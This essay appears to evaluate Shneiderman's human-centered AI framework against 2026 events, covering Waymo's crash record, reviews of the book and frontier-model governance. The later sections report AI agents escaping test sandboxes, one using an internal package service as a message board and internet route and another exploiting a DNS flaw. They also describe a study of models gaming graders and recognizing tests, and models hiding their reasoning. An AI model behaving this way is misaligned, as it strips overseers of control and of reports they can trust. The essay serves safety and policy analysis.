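Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This is awkward for Shneiderman because, as *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman* describes it, he preferred "safety-first cars", in which AI improves parking, lane following and collision avoidance, to cars that operate without humans.

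Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the older miles in the figures may have been driven by rather different cars. The figures are also little help in judging freeway driving, because Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California for only about half a year before the pause in May. Both are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

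One defense of Shneiderman is that people still have a part in the driving. Remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble, which is why Reimer considers the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous. In his book, Shneiderman expected drivers to need less control as regional centers, similar to air traffic control, took on more supervision. But a remote employee who occasionally helps a car has far less control over it than a patient has over a pain pump with a hand-held trigger. If both count as high human control, almost every commercial system probably does too.

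A better defense is that Waymo compared its cars with ordinary human drivers, none of whom were driving the car Shneiderman recommends, which has a person at the wheel and very good automatic collision avoidance. The figures therefore cannot show which design is safer. The November failures also involved road closures and police signals, which an attentive driver would probably have understood. Waymo's record is evidence against the idea that a car needs continuous human control to be safe, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that someone must supervise the fleet and be able to take it off the road.

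### What reviewers made of the book

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, liked the 2022 book. *Book Review* (2022), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), calls Shneiderman a "kindred spirit". The reviewer makes minor complaints that the book repeats itself, cites too little recent research from the field, and discusses accident investigation at length although little of that is unique to AI. Shneiderman could fairly answer the last complaint by saying that his proposal is meant to borrow from older industries.

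A review in The New Atlantis is much harsher. The reviewer mocks the four nested levels as ever more bureaucracy and argues that the structure gives managers more information about people and more control over them, rather than empowering them. New York's experience partly counters this criticism. The city department missed nearly everything, and the Comptroller, a further layer of oversight, discovered this by rechecking the same audits. Extra layers are worth having when each one examines the evidence itself, but they add little when they pass along the same company's assurances, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

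The reviewer's point about control is harder to answer. Shneiderman's book also suggests letting police, fire and ambulance crews take control of nearby cars in special cases. The reviewer observes that a human would then be in control, but not the driver. Waymo's passengers are in a similar position today, since the people who can intervene work for the company. The design goal of "human control" is therefore incomplete until the designer specifies who controls what.

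The same reviewer cites Shneiderman's advice that each development team appoint a "bias testing leader" to assess its data and programs, and asks who checks the leader. In Shneiderman's structure, the organization's review board does, and beyond it an outside auditor who can recompute the results from the raw records. But the auditor needs access to those records, which New York's auditors often lack. The reviewer is right, though, to ask what "fairness" means. New York's law requires auditors to measure differences by race and sex, but not by age or disability, and does not fix how large a difference is too large. Lawmakers have to make that choice, because a bias testing leader has no authority to make it for everyone else.

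In *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, published in a business ethics journal in 2024, Jay Killoran and Andrew Park admire the practical advice in Shneiderman's book but object to its scale for measuring trustworthiness. Many of the scale's items, such as "fairness was tested", are subjective, and Killoran and Park worry that companies could use a score to justify a system instead of testing it properly. They doubt that anyone can put trustworthiness, dignity and justice on a common scale, and would rather give developers incentives to test systems before deployment and build in human control.

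The hiring example justifies their worry, because an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.70 could truthfully report that it had tested for fairness. The best reply on Shneiderman's behalf is that a checklist can be useful without measuring trustworthiness, as long as each item names the groups compared, the data, the result and the threshold. An outsider could then check every item. Combining the items into a single score would undo much of that benefit, because a buyer who saw only the total could not tell a tool that rejects too many women from one with poor documentation.

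## Does the structure hold for frontier models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An auditor can judge a hiring tool by a few numbers because it does one job, but nobody can list all the jobs a frontier model might do. Developers also often use their frontier models internally before anyone outside the company has seen them.

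### Tests that a model can recognize

No frontier model has a complete specification for engineers to verify it against. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but a rule such as "be honest" does not tell a tester what counts as a pass in every situation. Testing a sample of tasks can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks. A team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, but if a million users each gave the model one task, there would be about 100.

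That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and training can undermine this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer hopes that the model learns to do what people want. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what people want, nobody can tell a reward-seeking model from the intended one by watching its behavior.

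Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The measure is a simple difference:

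gap = (share of promises broken when the grader rewards finishing) − (share broken when the grader rewards honesty)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the company's leadership.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time in the first condition and 24 percent in the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, a gap of 78 points. The late version also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The team checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each one had been trained to please.

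The study shows that ordinary training for ability can produce reward-seeking, but not how common it is in the models people use, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and most of the tests involved code. Simply stating the grader's preference in the instructions would not work as a test. When researchers did this, some models recognized the test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

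Reward-seeking also makes the audit trail less reliable, because a frontier model, unlike an aircraft, can adjust what it records to satisfy an investigator. The model's closest equivalent to a cockpit recording is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, which may leave out important considerations. Højmark and colleagues cite results from an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It found signs of attention to grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model had written nothing about it.

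Engineers can also record what the model does, such as the files it opens and the connections it makes, which is harder to disguise. Somebody has to watch those records, and in October 2026 an outside review by METR, which tests frontier models, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Shneiderman's advice to test and keep records still applies, but a team now also needs to check whether its other tests can be trusted.

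### OpenAI's pauses and the doubts of its staff

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a detailed example of a frontier developer acting on warnings. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. The agents had used an internal service for software packages as a message board and a route to the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The service crashed on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day. The company later called the incident a "warning shot", but it was more than a near miss because the models had compromised another company's systems.

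In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the top level on the company's scale.

The next incident was a true near miss. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described this as a failure of the kill switch. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its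 most capable models until October 1 and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI then changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

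The company also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

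Shneiderman asks managers to detect warnings, investigate them, publish them and change their practices in response. The weak point is who makes the decisions. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to his internal review board is its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top management may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees that decision. The group also settles disputes over whether to disclose an incident.

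By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In November Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

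Anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these fears. Staff taking their warnings to a reporter is still a bad sign for a safety culture, since Reason's work on reporting suggests that people use internal channels when they see them get results. In the companies' favor, OpenAI has at least twice stopped work that it wanted to finish. A company that pauses alone can also lose ground to its rivals. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach.

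### Who can inspect or stop a frontier model?

The US government has shown that it can halt access to a frontier model, but it has not published the standard it applies. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until July 1. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July.

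Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, sees this as licensing in all but name. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could use such a power to favor allies, and calls for disclosure rules and court review. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret and that nobody outside could say which models it covered. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS reported. The legal basis is also thin. Just Security argued that the government could not require approval before release unless an existing or new statute allowed it. Export controls gave it another route.

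Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the required risk assessments to models released outside the company. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

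California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send summaries of the risks they find in internal use to the state. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

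| Arrangement | Before internal use | Before release | After release or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | No | Government access, if the developer agrees | No |
| US export controls | Not so far | An implied threat | Forced the withdrawal of two models |
| EU AI Act | Developer's own assessment, in some cases | Developer's own assessment and tests | Incident reports; the Commission can order withdrawal |
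| California | No, though developers report on risks from internal use | Developer publishes its own assessment | Incident reports, fines |
| New York (from 2027) | No | Developer publishes its safety plan | Incident reports, fines |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | If OpenAI agrees | If OpenAI agrees | If OpenAI agrees |

Developers can start using a frontier model without approval from any of these governments. A check before release, like the certification Shneiderman borrows from aviation, would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant that model for customers.

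Outside audits could fill part of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR and two other groups would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They will see far more than New York's hiring auditors usually do. They are still weak overseers by Shneiderman's 2017 criteria, because they cannot subpoena evidence or enforce recommendations. Apollo is also less independent as an assessor because it wrote the reward-seeking study jointly with OpenAI, which gave it access to unreleased versions of o3.

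OpenAI has endorsed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors, which would give such work a firmer basis. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, also wants mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases, and a clear view of how companies use models internally, which is closer to what crash investigators have.

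Courts act last. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. The suit may force improvements, but it may also lead developers to write less down. US aviation reduced that problem by waiving penalties for many violations that pilots report themselves. Legislators could copy that waiver and its limits, protecting a developer that reports a near miss but not one whose model has broken into someone else's computers.

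Shneiderman judges such policies by whether they specify "who does what by when". In November 2023 he applied this test to two documents published within days of each other. He praised President Biden's order on AI for giving federal agencies more than 90 tasks, mostly with deadlines of 60 to 180 days. He thought the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries backed at a British summit, offered well-worn phrases and no immediate action, though he allowed that the world might need both approaches. The Biden order's precise deadlines did not prevent Trump from later repealing it. The secret US framework of 2026 fails the same test, since the public cannot know what a developer must show, or to whom.

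### If the first serious accident cannot be undone

Aviation became safe partly by studying its crashes. Each accident was terrible but limited, and the industry could correct the fault afterward. But a frontier model could copy itself to computers that its developer does not control, or help someone make a biological weapon that starts a pandemic. Withdrawing the model might not stop the harm, and an audit trail would help investigators explain the disaster but not reverse it. If such accidents are possible, a structure that improves mainly by learning from failures could improve too late.

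Shneiderman has not given this much weight. In the same 2023 comments he welcomed the White House order for moving the discussion away from "long-term worries and vague threats" toward preventing present harms. But his structure offers a partial answer, because near-miss reports and reviews before launch are meant to help people learn before the worst happens.

The events of 2026 partly support that answer. In July, agents reached another company's systems. In September, monitors caught an escape within minutes, and OpenAI cited its own slow response to justify a faster way of stopping jobs. However, the September agent escaped by a new route after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls, so fixing one hole had not made the environment secure. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which should find some of the remaining holes before a model in training does.

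Near misses teach less if the most dangerous models produce fewer of them. A pilot knows when a plane has nearly hit a mountain, but a model that can tell when people are watching may behave well only until they stop. A month with few near misses could then mean either that the model is safe or that it has become better at hiding. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". According to the same sources, the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for it. The reward-seeking study suggests why a model might behave well only when watched, since one that does so to please a grader loses that reason once it believes no grader is present.

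Staged release works well against misuse and rare errors, because a small group of users can reveal a problem before it reaches millions. It offers less protection against a model that is dangerous to its own developer. At OpenAI, a model already has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages in the second stage.

Safety cases come closest to meeting the objection, because the developer has to argue before any accident that a model is safe, and a reviewer can reject a poor argument. If the evidence is the model's good behavior in tests, reward-seeking undermines the argument. The argument is stronger if it assumes that the model may be trying to escape and shows that the barriers and monitors would still hold. Even that evidence goes out of date, because barriers that stop this year's strongest model may not stop next year's.

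The near-miss reply therefore works for models that people can still catch, but it gets weaker as models become harder to monitor. OpenAI appears to accept this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of ability before going further. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. Review would then happen before the dangerous model exists, as the objection requires. The plan leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass the check.
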